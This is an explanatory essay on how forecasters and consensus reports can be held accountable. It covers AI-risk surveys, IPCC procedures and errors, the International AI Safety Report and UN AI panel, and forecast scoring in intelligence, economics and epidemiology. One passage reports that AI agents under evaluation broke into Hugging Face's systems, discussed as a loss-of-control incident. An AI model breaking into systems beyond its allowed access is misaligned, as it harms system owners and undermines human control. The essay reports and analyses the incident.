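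The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after people arrived. Neither starting point is a forecast that can be scored by 2030, and participants found popular topics, such as AI's early economic effects and its progress on many capabilities, of little use in judging the risk. A community could therefore forecast benchmark results very accurately and still be no closer to agreement about extinction.

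### Letting a panel decide

A third approach, intersubjective resolution, applies when people will see the outcome but disagree about how to describe it. The Forecasting Research Institute used it for the panel question whose results it misreported in 2025. The question described three scenarios for AI in 2030: a slow one in which AI is a capable assistant, a moderate one in which it is an effective collaborator, and a rapid one in which it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. No instrument can measure which scenario has come true, so the institute asked its expert panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030.

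The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is a different claim. Similarly, someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might give the candidate a 90% chance of winning.

Panellists with very different beliefs can give the same answer. One might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" whatever happens, because some people are easily impressed, and so think a majority will almost certainly not choose it. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel chooses "rapid", and expect nobody to choose it otherwise. Both should answer 23%, because the institute scores answers by squared error, which makes the probability-weighted average of the possible results the best answer.

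After readers objected, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". But the probabilities were still unknown, because nobody had asked for them. At least one panellist admitted having answered the wrong question, and others may have done the same without noticing.

Later surveys asked for probabilities. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people how likely it was that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match for 2030. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario 14%, the moderate one 47.4% and the slow one 38.6%. The drop from the earlier 23% to 14% does not show that experts became more sceptical, because the earlier survey did not ask for probabilities and the two surveys covered different groups of people. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research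 Institute asked its own panel how likely it was that more than half of the panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%.

These questions are better, but the answers still combine a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and thinks the panel would recognise it 90% of the time if it happened and wrongly announce it 10% of the time if it didn't. The forecaster should then answer 18%, nearly double their own estimate. The distortion is worse for rare events. If a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening and the panel has a 1% chance of wrongly declaring that it has, the answer should be about 1.1%, almost all of it due to possible panel error. Readers could separate the two beliefs if the survey also asked forecasters directly how likely they think the event is. Most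 readers want that direct answer, although it can't be scored.

### What forecasters can still answer for

People who make claims about 2100 can still be accountable for how they change their minds. The sceptic in the institute's example has made a commitment, so if METR reports the warning sign and the sceptic still says 1%, colleagues can ask why without waiting for a catastrophe. The same applies to a worried person who has said which results would be reassuring. If a warning sign fails to appear, that person should lower their estimate by roughly the amount they wrote down in advance. They may have a good reason not to, such as a flaw in METR's test, but they have to explain it.

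A long-term forecast also commits a researcher to later estimates. A researcher who shares the experts' median estimates puts the risk of extinction at 3% by 2100, with 1.1 percentage points of that before 2050. If humanity survives to 2050 and nothing else has changed, the researcher's estimate for the rest of the century should be about 1.9%. If it is still 3%, something must have made the later decades look more dangerous, and others can ask the researcher what it was.

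Forecasters can also be judged on whether their answers are consistent. Someone who gives extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.225% chance, and a 1% chance if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, can't give that arrival more than a 22.5% chance. A 50% chance of arrival would imply at least a 0.5% chance of extinction, which exceeds the 0.225% total. This check requires individual forecasts, because a group's medians can be inconsistent even when each member's answers are consistent.

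A community can also forecast its own opinion. Participants in the 2023 study found that one of the most informative things they could learn by 2030 was whether their peers had changed their minds about the risk. An organiser could ask researchers now what their field's median estimate of the risk will be in 2030, and score the answers that year. A researcher who expects the median to fall, and who trusts the field to respond to good evidence, should already have an estimate below the current median. The scores would show who understood the field, but the field could still be wrong about AI.

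All of these checks can expose someone who ignores evidence or holds contradictory beliefs, but they can't show whether 3% or 0.38% is closer to the truth, since a careful and consistent person could hold either. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) makes the more modest case that even small gains in knowledge, confined to the next one to five years, would be very valuable when so many lives are at stake. Some of the sceptics in the 2023 study didn't think the exact number mattered much for policy. One of them considered even a 1% risk high, and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of most of humanity dying than to a 25% chance.

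## How scientific consensus reports answer for their errors

Governments seldom act on the median of a forecasting tournament. On climate change they have relied on long reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988 and whose authors have to agree on a text. The first report came out in 1990, so readers have had time to find out which parts were wrong. If readers can hold a report's authors to account as well as they can forecasters, a research community may not need a median forecast.

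### How the IPCC settles its wording

Governments and other organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists chooses the authors for their expertise while balancing region, gender and discipline. As Bommasani explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), the authors divide into three working groups, on the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. They reach agreement by discussion rather than by voting. Where they can't agree, they may describe the competing interpretations. Because they work on a single text, they also have a chance to notice contradictions of the kind that majority votes on separate claims can produce.

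Outside experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors have to respond to every comment, and review editors check that they do. For the 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors responded to more than 78,000 comments.

Finally, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line with the authors, who can veto any change that misstates the science. Governments are an unusual forum because they question the authors and also help write the text. They therefore share responsibility for its errors and can't easily disown it later.

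The authors express probabilities in words that have fixed meanings:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A probability range is harder to score than a single probability. If the authors call 100 unrelated outcomes "likely", anywhere from about 66 to 100 of them could happen and still fit the scale. If only 40 happened, that would show the authors had been overconfident. If 98 happened, that would suggest they had been too cautious, but they could reply that 98% is within the range.

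Many readers don't understand the IPCC's probability terms as it intends. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues showed Americans sentences from the 2007 report and asked what probabilities the authors meant. The answers were too close to 50%. People took "very likely" to mean well under 90% and "very unlikely" to mean well over 10%. Giving them the IPCC's table of definitions helped little, but printing the numbers beside the words in each sentence helped more. A later study led by Budescu found the same tendency across 24 countries. The IPCC still mostly uses the words alone and explains them in a footnote.

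This misreading can make people too forgiving. If a "very likely" event doesn't happen, a forecast of 90% gets a Brier score of 0.81. A reader who took "very likely" to mean 70% would score the same forecast at 0.49.

### Checking old projections

In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures that followed. Four came from IPCC reports and the rest from research papers. Ten of the 17 were consistent with the observations.

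Each projection depended on an assumption about future emissions, so a model could represent the climate correctly and still project too much warming because people burned less coal than expected. Hausfather's team allowed for this by comparing projected and actual warming per unit of extra trapped heat. Suppose a model projected 0.6°C of warming from an extra 1.2 watts per square metre, but the actual increase was 0.8 watts and the actual warming was 0.4°C. The projection was 50% too high, but the projected and actual warming were both 0.5°C for each extra watt. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations.

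The best-known case is the middle scenario that climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988. It projected about 50% too much warming, largely because it overestimated the growth of methane and of the chlorofluorocarbons that governments later restricted.

Tetlock's experts also defended failed forecasts by saying that a condition had not been met. But the climate modellers had stated their assumptions as numbers, so others could test that defence, and it did not explain the errors in three of the projections.

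The IPCC's first report projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if governments did little to control emissions, and about 0.2°C or less under three scenarios with tighter controls. Temperatures have since risen by roughly 0.2°C per decade. Readers can judge the report by the scenario that came closest to actual emissions, instead of relying on whichever projection a critic or supporter chooses to quote.

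### The glacier that would vanish by 2035

The IPCC's most famous error was in its 2007 volume on the effects of climate change. One passage gave a "very high" likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 or perhaps sooner. It also implied that they covered 500,000 square kilometres, more than ten times their real area.

The IPCC's authors had cited a report by the conservation group WWF, which relied on a 1999 magazine article that quoted an Indian glaciologist. The area figures resemble those in a 1996 study of glaciers outside the polar regions, which gave the year as 2350, so 2035 may have been a copying error. In late 2009 a paper published by the Indian government questioned claims of rapid melting, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". About two months later, after glaciologists had traced the sources, the IPCC admitted that its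 authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence.

Pachauri and the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. The council's 2010 report found that reviewers had questioned the glacier passage before publication and that the authors had not adequately addressed the comments. The IPCC later adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, clearer rules for sources outside scientific journals, and a procedure for correcting errors.

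The council also found that many of the conclusions about future effects in the 2007 summary specified no period or emissions scenario, and that authors had attached "high confidence" to statements so vague that they were hard to refute.

Critics could expose the glacier error before 2035 because the text cited its source, so they could trace the claim and find almost no evidence for it. A median forecast of 2035 from anonymous experts would have been just as wrong and much harder to investigate. However, the mistake got through two rounds of review, and the delegates who approved the summary line by line never discussed it because it appeared only in the full report.

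### Whether consensus leans towards caution

The glacier date was alarmist, but some scholars think the IPCC more often errs by understating the threat. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, and they expect a false alarm to damage their reputations more than an underestimate would. If every author has to accept the text, the most worrying possibilities may be cut first.

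The IPCC's 2007 report projected that sea level would rise 18–59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets because scientists didn't understand it well enough. The report stated this exclusion, but a policymaker who saw only the range could easily have mistaken 59 centimetres for the worst case.

Hausfather's team, however, found no general tendency for climate models to underestimate warming. Brysse and her colleagues could still be right, because caution should affect estimates most where scientists disagree about the mechanism, as they do about ice sheets. The IPCC has partly accepted their argument. In 2021 it gave a likely range for sea-level rise and added that a rise of nearly 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high.

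This problem would be worse for AI researchers who want to copy the IPCC. Bommasani acknowledges that seeking consensus can lead people to play down extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about these.

### Two reports on AI

The closest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. The report drew on more than 100 experts, and advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on the draft. China nominated an adviser, but the list of nominating countries does not include the United States, where companies build most of the leading models.

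These advisers gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. Governments therefore could not weaken the conclusions, but they are not committed to them either. The report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has "ultimate responsibility" for the text, though according to its disclaimer it doesn't necessarily represent his views or those of any other contributor. Readers who find an error know whom to question about it, but they can't tell which contributors, if any, believed the mistaken claim.

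The United Nations now has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), with 40 members and Bengio as one of two co-chairs. The panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists. Its preliminary report, published in July, represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

Because the two groups share a leader and several other contributors, a legislator shouldn't count their agreement as two independent opinions.

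Unlike the IPCC, neither group makes its own numerical forecasts. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030, developed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. They call all four plausible but assign no probabilities. The UN panel lists "short-term", "medium-term" and "long-term" developments, with self-improving agents in the last group, but gives no dates for these periods.

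The IPCC doesn't usually give probabilities for its emissions scenarios either, but those scenarios describe what people might do, and the IPCC commits to a temperature range for each. The OECD's four scenarios describe the result itself. Almost anything that happens by 2030 will resemble one of them, so no outcome could show that it was wrong to call all four plausible.

### Statements that events can test

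Both reports do contain some testable numbers, which the authors took from other people's forecasts and measurements:

| Statement | Source | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance that AI scores 75% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2030 | Forecasting Research Institute survey, in the AI Safety Report | Best overall score of 88% by mid-2026 |
| If the trend continues, AI completes software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 | METR's measurements, in the AI Safety Report | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
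| AI uses 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030 | Forecasting Research Institute survey, in the AI Safety Report | Not yet known |
| US productivity growth of 1.2% a year to 2030 | Survey of economists and others, in the UN report | Not yet known |

The mathematics forecast failed first. The UN panel's figure of 88% covers problems from olympiad to research level, so AI has almost certainly passed 75% on the easier ones, about four years ahead of the median forecast. It has also passed the 55% that the same experts expected by 2027. The full distribution of their forecasts would show how much this progress should have surprised them, but the AI Safety Report gives only the median.

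AI has also improved faster at software tasks than the report's trend implied. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could complete tasks about 30 minutes long with 80% success, and that this length was doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would take about 18 months to reach 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR published a result of that length about five months after the report's cut-off for evidence.

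The productivity forecast is hard to check because the UN panel's report describes it in two ways. The main text presents the 1.2% as AI's contribution to annual growth in total factor productivity, which is the output growth that extra workers and equipment can't explain. A footnote presents it as productivity growth from all causes. If productivity grows by 1.2% a year and AI accounts for a third of that, the footnote will be right and the main text's figure will be three times too high.

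A qualitative statement has already caused more difficulty than any of these numbers. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current AI systems "lack the capabilities" to pose a risk of loss of control. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems, which host AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a special brief on the incident. Bengio commented that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system.

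Whether the February statement was wrong depends on how loss of control is defined. The AI Safety Report defines it as AI operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". People stopped the Hugging Face incident, so it doesn't meet that definition. The UN brief requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, and the panel found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that they can. A critic can therefore cite the UN definition, while a defender can cite the report's and add that "current systems" meant those of early 2026, since newer ones arrived every few months.

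The UN brief neither predicts severe loss of control nor treats uncertainty about it as evidence that AI will stay controllable. This may be an honest account of what 40 experts can agree on, but it is consistent with any outcome.

### A proposal for NeurIPS

Bommasani thinks AI policy has enough ways to produce evidence and at least one good way to summarise it, but no way to form a consensus where researchers don't already agree. Bommasani's paper, written before the UN panel took shape, proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, should take on this role. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, and the conference has a reputation that policymakers might respect.

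Bommasani suggests starting with trials that need few resources. A standing group could work on disputed questions through the year, a special track could invite papers that try to resolve them, and the conference could hold debates and survey researchers before and after the event. Two possible subjects are which tests of AI models are trustworthy and whether laws should single out models by the amount of computing power used to train them.

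Many researchers would object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on policy and that both subjects depend on technical expertise. Bommasani answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by saying that climate scientists also disagreed, and that opponents can still agree on better measurements or on how to reduce their uncertainty. NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from AI companies, which have an interest in the answers. Bommasani expects conflict-of-interest rules to manage this, as they do when the conference reviews papers.

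The surveys would add most to accountability, because they could show how many researchers held each view before anyone negotiated a text. But a consensus that computing power is a good guide to danger would still be hard to score unless researchers said what they expected to follow from it, such as how many of the next 20 models found to have dangerous abilities would fall below the legal threshold.

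### Counting agreement directly

A survey can measure agreement without any negotiation. In June 2023 the philosopher Peter Vickers and colleagues asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries how far they agreed with the single statement that science had established beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Someone at the scientist's own institution usually sent the invitation, and answering took about ten seconds. Their paper, *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, reports that 6,807 (33.9%) replied. Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus* calls this the highest response rate ever for a large global survey of scientists.

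Only 93.2% agreed, which seems low for a well-established fact. Physicists agreed about as often as everyone else, so ignorance of the subject doesn't explain the disagreement. Vickers and colleagues suggest that some respondents think nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt, while others were careless or enjoyed being contrary. One respondent explained that a virus had triggered the disease but that lifestyle and other illnesses were also causes. A survey on a contested question about AI would contain the same noise, so the highest agreement it could measure may be close to 93%.

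People who replied late agreed less. Halfway through, after 4,505 replies, agreement was 95.2%. The final figure was 93.2%, so only about 89% of the remaining 2,302 agreed. If that pattern extends to the two-thirds who never answered, agreement among everyone asked is below 93.2%.

Critics of the project object that science is about truth, not majority opinion. Harald Wiltsche, who coordinated the survey at Linköping University (2025), answers that well-founded consensus is the best available indicator of current knowledge, though not the same as truth. Continental drift supports both sides. Vickers and colleagues note that from the 1930s to the 1950s, scientists in the United States and Britain tended to dismiss the idea, while those in some other countries, such as South Africa, were more open to it. A survey at the time would have recorded a mistaken majority, but it would also have shown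 policymakers that opinion varied between countries and given later geologists the record that Hanson wanted.

The share of scientists who agree with a claim is not the probability that the claim is true. Suppose every AI researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that a certain safety method works. All of them might tick "agree" on a survey, which would then show unanimous support for a claim that each of them thinks has a 40% chance of being false. Agreement about what today's models can do also doesn't settle what next year's will do. Researchers who agree on every benchmark score may still disagree about when to expect human-level AI, with some saying 2028 and others 2080.

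The method could collect forecasts if the organisers replaced the statement with a dated question and the five-point scale with a probability. It could also help settle forecasts whose outcomes are matters of judgement, since thousands of scientists could say within a month whether they thought a milestone had been reached. By January 2025 the network had grown to 80 institutions with about 50,000 scientists, but its organisers were still looking for permanent funding.

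### What made the climate reports checkable

The IPCC has returned to the same questions in each edition of its assessment report. In 2001 it said that greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007, and in 2013 it said that human influence was "extremely likely" (at least 95%) to be the main cause. Readers can see when the IPCC changed its judgment and ask what evidence led to the change.

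Consensus reports on AI also come out in repeated editions, and at shorter intervals. The first International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025 and the second 13 months later. Updates came out in between, and the second update covered technical safeguards and risk management (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says on its *Preliminary Report* page that its next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in May 2027.

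But the questions change more between editions. The 2026 AI Safety Report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. According to its chapter on future capabilities, events since the first edition have been largely consistent with the rapid progress outlined there, but the chapter doesn't list which statements held up. This is a self-assessment, and readers can't calculate a score from it.

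AI reports also lack a measure as durable as global temperature. Temperature meant much the same thing in 2020 as in 1970, so Hausfather could test 50-year-old projections against it. A benchmark on which AI already scores 88% will be of little use for measuring progress between now and 2030. Electricity use and productivity will last longer as measures, but they depend more on how widely people use AI than on what it can do.

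AI reports could make better use of scenarios by giving a forecast for each. Bengio and colleagues already note that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and would be roughly 3,000 times greater by 2030 if that continued. They could add the length of software task they expect AI to complete with that much computing power, and with a tenth as much. If companies then built fewer data centres than planned, readers could separate errors about investment from errors about AI, as Hausfather's team separated errors about emissions from errors about physics. Readers would also discover errors much sooner than in climate science, since AI had overtaken the Bengio report's mathematics forecast within five months of publication.

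## Whether keeping score has improved other fields

Advocates of scoring forecasts usually expect it both to show when a field was wrong and to make the field better. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that keeping score makes people better forecasters as well as holding them accountable. Scores could also change how a field uses its forecasts. Intelligence agencies, economists, epidemiologists and social scientists have kept score for long enough to show that one of these effects often occurs without the others.

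### The IARPA tournament

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, had five university-based groups compete at forecasting world events. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Each group could recruit forecasters and combine their answers however it liked, and the group with the best Brier score won.

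The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. According to *Forecasting tournaments*, its best combined forecasts beat the other teams by 40% and the simple average of forecasts by untrained people working alone by 60%. The largest gain came from better statistical methods of combining the forecasts, including moving the result away from 50%, which improved on a simple average by about 35%. Recruiting better forecasters, training them and having them work together added roughly 10% each.

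The project could separate these effects because it ran experiments inside the contest. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe randomly assigning volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without training. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Team members shared news and criticised one another's reasoning. In the second year, the project also put the 60 most accurate forecasters from the first year, the original "superforecasters", into teams of 12.

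The table gives average second-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used Brier's original scale, so the figures here are half of theirs.

| Group | Forecasts in first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, no training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
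| Team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Everyone in the table could see their own Brier score and a leaderboard. Since every group was scored, the experiment shows what training and teamwork add when forecasters are scored, but not the effect of scoring itself.

Scoring made it possible to find the superforecasters. They did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if their success in the first had been luck. Some of their lead may have come from effort, since they made 7.8 predictions per question while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. Having a flattering title and working with other good forecasters may also have helped.

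The results of a single question could have suggested that training and teamwork made forecasts worse. In late 2011 forecasters estimated the chance of a deadly clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates over the following weeks. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone.

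Tetlock and colleagues also suspected that people in polarised debates would make more careful claims if a tournament might expose their errors. The IARPA contest could not test this, because its forecasters were volunteers rather than rivals in a public dispute.

### What the agencies kept

US intelligence agencies started their own prediction market on a classified network in 2010. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on it, trading points instead of money. One official they interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market. The market's funding ran out in 2020. The agencies also circulated the Good Judgment Project's training module, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include forecasts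 made with the project's methods in finished reports.

Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals how such projects could survive beyond the research stage. Sixty per cent of the answers cited bureaucratic politics, such as the lack of any office responsible for the tools, 56% cited decision-makers' lack of interest, and 48% cited people not knowing how accurate the forecasts were. One former analyst had thought the market's users were bored people "who did not have an actual job". Another interviewee speculated that mid-level bureaucrats would resist scoring because "it would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". If so, the people being scored have a reason to let the scoring lapse.

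These are opinions, and many of the interviewees had links to forecasting projects, but the history fits them. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) lists 14 US government forecasting programmes since 1994, of which 11 had closed by 2022. Research programmes are supposed to end, so closure alone doesn't mean they failed. But Ciocca and colleagues complain that some of them had no clear user in mind, and that promising methods often stall because nobody pays for the step from research to daily use.

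A later public platform moved from Georgetown University to the University of Maryland and then to the research organisation RAND. RAND (2025) described its ambition to become the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions, but the programme has also closed, leaving an archive of 200,901 forecasts and 298 scored questions. In May 2026 Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, were still explaining to US analysts how forecasting could fit into their existing methods.

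Britain's government went further, at least for a time, by launching a forecasting tournament called Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020. A year later, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had used it, according to Penn Global's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar*.

Since 2015, US intelligence agencies' standards have tied words to ranges of probability, so that "likely" means 55–80%. This makes reports easier to score, but Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that most intelligence organisations still did not track their accuracy.

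It is hard to compare the accuracy of a prediction market with that of written reports when the reports don't give numerical probabilities. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, concluded that the classified market had been more accurate than traditional reports. To score the reports, they had five outside analysts state their own forecasts on the same questions, then read the reports and infer the probabilities. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputed the conclusion.

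MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, has collected objections from analysts who think they should not be scored at all. One is that a useful warning has to come early, before the analyst is confident, so judging analysts by accuracy would make them wait too long. This objection would be fair if scoring meant counting hits and misses, but a proper scoring rule does not penalise an early warning that gives an event a 15% chance if such warnings come true 15% of the time.

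### A Canadian unit that scored its own reports

Alan Barnes ran the Middle East and Africa division of a Canadian government intelligence secretariat. He had his analysts attach a probability to each forecast, so that "very unlikely" meant 10%, and he tracked whether the predicted events happened. The psychologist David Mandel explained in Policy Options that the officials who received the reports saw only the words.

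*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 strategic intelligence forecasts made between 2005 and 2011. Ninety-four per cent were on the right side of 50%, and the Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.24.

Some of the questions were probably easy. For example, one forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were unclear. When they included these forecasts and gave the outcomes intermediate values, the score rose only to 0.090.

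The scores showed that the analysts were too cautious, which few critics of intelligence agencies would have guessed. Events they called 75% likely happened more often than that, and events they called 25% likely happened less often. They were most cautious on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers, which Mandel attributes to the pressure to get important calls right. A manager could largely correct the error by reading 75% as 90% and 25% as 10%, with similar changes elsewhere on the scale. This reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Telling these analysts to hedge more in response to the Iraq failure would have made their forecasts worse.

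*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) also found underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words. Neither study compared the analysts with a similar unit that didn't keep score, so they can't show that scoring made anyone more accurate.

### Economists and recessions

Economists' forecasts have been on public record for decades. The firm Consensus Economics collects growth forecasts from banks and research institutes every month and publishes the average. In 2001 Prakash Loungani, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, compared these averages with 60 recessions from the 1990s and found that they had predicted two of them a year ahead.

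*How Well Are Recessions and Recoveries Forecast?* (Loungani and Tamirisa, 2009) re-examined the private forecasters' record after the financial crisis. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) extended the count to 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. That sample included 153 recessions, defined as years in which a country's output fell.

| Date of the consensus forecast | Recessions forecast | Recessions missed | False alarms |
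|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 148 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 139 | 18 |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 69 | 27 |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 35 | 33 |

In April of the year before, the private consensus was wrong about recessions 156 times, counting false alarms. Someone who never forecast a recession would have been wrong 153 times. Even in October of the recession year, economists still expected growth in 35 cases. The IMF did about as well, missing 147 recessions compared with 148 for the private consensus. The two sets of errors were so closely correlated that neither forecast was much of a check on the other.

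Missing a recession is not always a mistake, because a growth forecast is a central estimate. If there is a 25% chance that output will fall by 3% and a 75% chance that it will grow by 3%, the average is growth of 1.5%, so an economist who sees the danger should still forecast growth. But this can't excuse the whole record. In the April before a recession, most economists had not lowered their forecasts at all, and the average forecast was for growth of about 3%, close to the average for an ordinary year.

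The pattern is similar for probability forecasts. In a long-running survey, American forecasters estimate the chance that output will fall in each of the next few quarters. In 2009 Glenn Rudebusch and John Williams of the San Francisco Federal Reserve found that, several quarters ahead, these estimates were less accurate than a simple rule based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The forecasters did worse even though they had a record of their past failures and economists had known about the published rule since the 1980s.

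An and colleagues offer three kinds of explanation. Economists may lack the information, because data arrive late, models handle extremes badly, and some recessions follow shocks that nobody could foresee. They may absorb bad news too slowly. When the consensus for a country moved by one point over the winter, it typically moved another 0.35 points in the same direction by the following October, although a forecaster who used all the news at once would leave no such pattern. (The pattern disappeared in recession years, when economists revised quickly but still not far enough.)

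Or economists may lack the incentive to forecast recessions. Suppose an economist loses four units of reputation by forecasting a recession that doesn't come and gains three by forecasting one that does, but loses nothing by missing one that everyone else also misses. Forecasting a recession then improves the economist's expected reputation only if the probability of a recession exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. An economist who puts the chance at 40% will publish something close to the consensus, and so will colleagues who privately agree. Publishing the average forecast makes this easier, because everyone can see which forecast is safe.

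An and colleagues lean towards a lack of information as the reason economists miss recessions, partly because economists also miss booms, where a bold forecast would be less embarrassing. That evidence is not decisive, because a forecaster who wants to stay near the group will miss both.

The record improved. Before 2008, the consensus had forecast 25 of 70 recessions by April of the year they occurred, and from 2008 onwards it forecast 59 of 83. But 40 of those 83 came in 2009, when a global crisis was already obvious by April. Forecasts made by April of the previous year are a better test of foresight, and they caught no recessions before 2008 and only five from then on.

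Economists can also collectively predict recessions that don't happen. In October 2022, economists surveyed by *The Wall Street Journal* gave an average probability of 63% to an American recession within a year. No recession came, so their average forecast had a Brier score of 0.40. The interest-rate rule also wrongly predicted a recession.

The record has changed how some official forecasters work. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is legally required to review its own accuracy, and its *Forecast evaluation report 2025* looks back over 15 years of forecasts and sets out lessons for the next ones. *Learning from forecast errors* describes the Bank of England's methods for tracing particular errors to their economic causes, and the Bank has released the software. Outsiders can now also see why a forecast failed. It will take years to show whether this leads to better forecasts.

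### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Epidemiologists got their results much faster. From April 2020, a group based at the University of Massachusetts Amherst worked with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to run the Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, cases and hospital admissions every week. More than 90 research groups contributed. Each gave a range of possible values with probabilities, and the Hub combined them into one forecast.

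In 2022 Estee Cramer, Evan Ray and many of the contributors published an evaluation of the forecasts of deaths up to October 2021. They compared 27 models with a baseline that predicted the coming weeks would resemble the last one. A third of the models failed to beat it. The combined forecast was the most consistently accurate. Individual models did well in some states and months and badly in others, so an official who picked one in advance would have taken a considerable risk.

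Cases were harder to forecast. Velma Lopez and colleagues reported in 2024 that combined forecasts again did better than most single models, but that all of them failed when the epidemic changed direction. Reported cases should fall inside a 95% range 95% of the time, but they did so less than half the time while cases were climbing in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. Combining models can't cancel an error they all share, and most of them were slow to predict waves, much as economists are slow to predict recessions.

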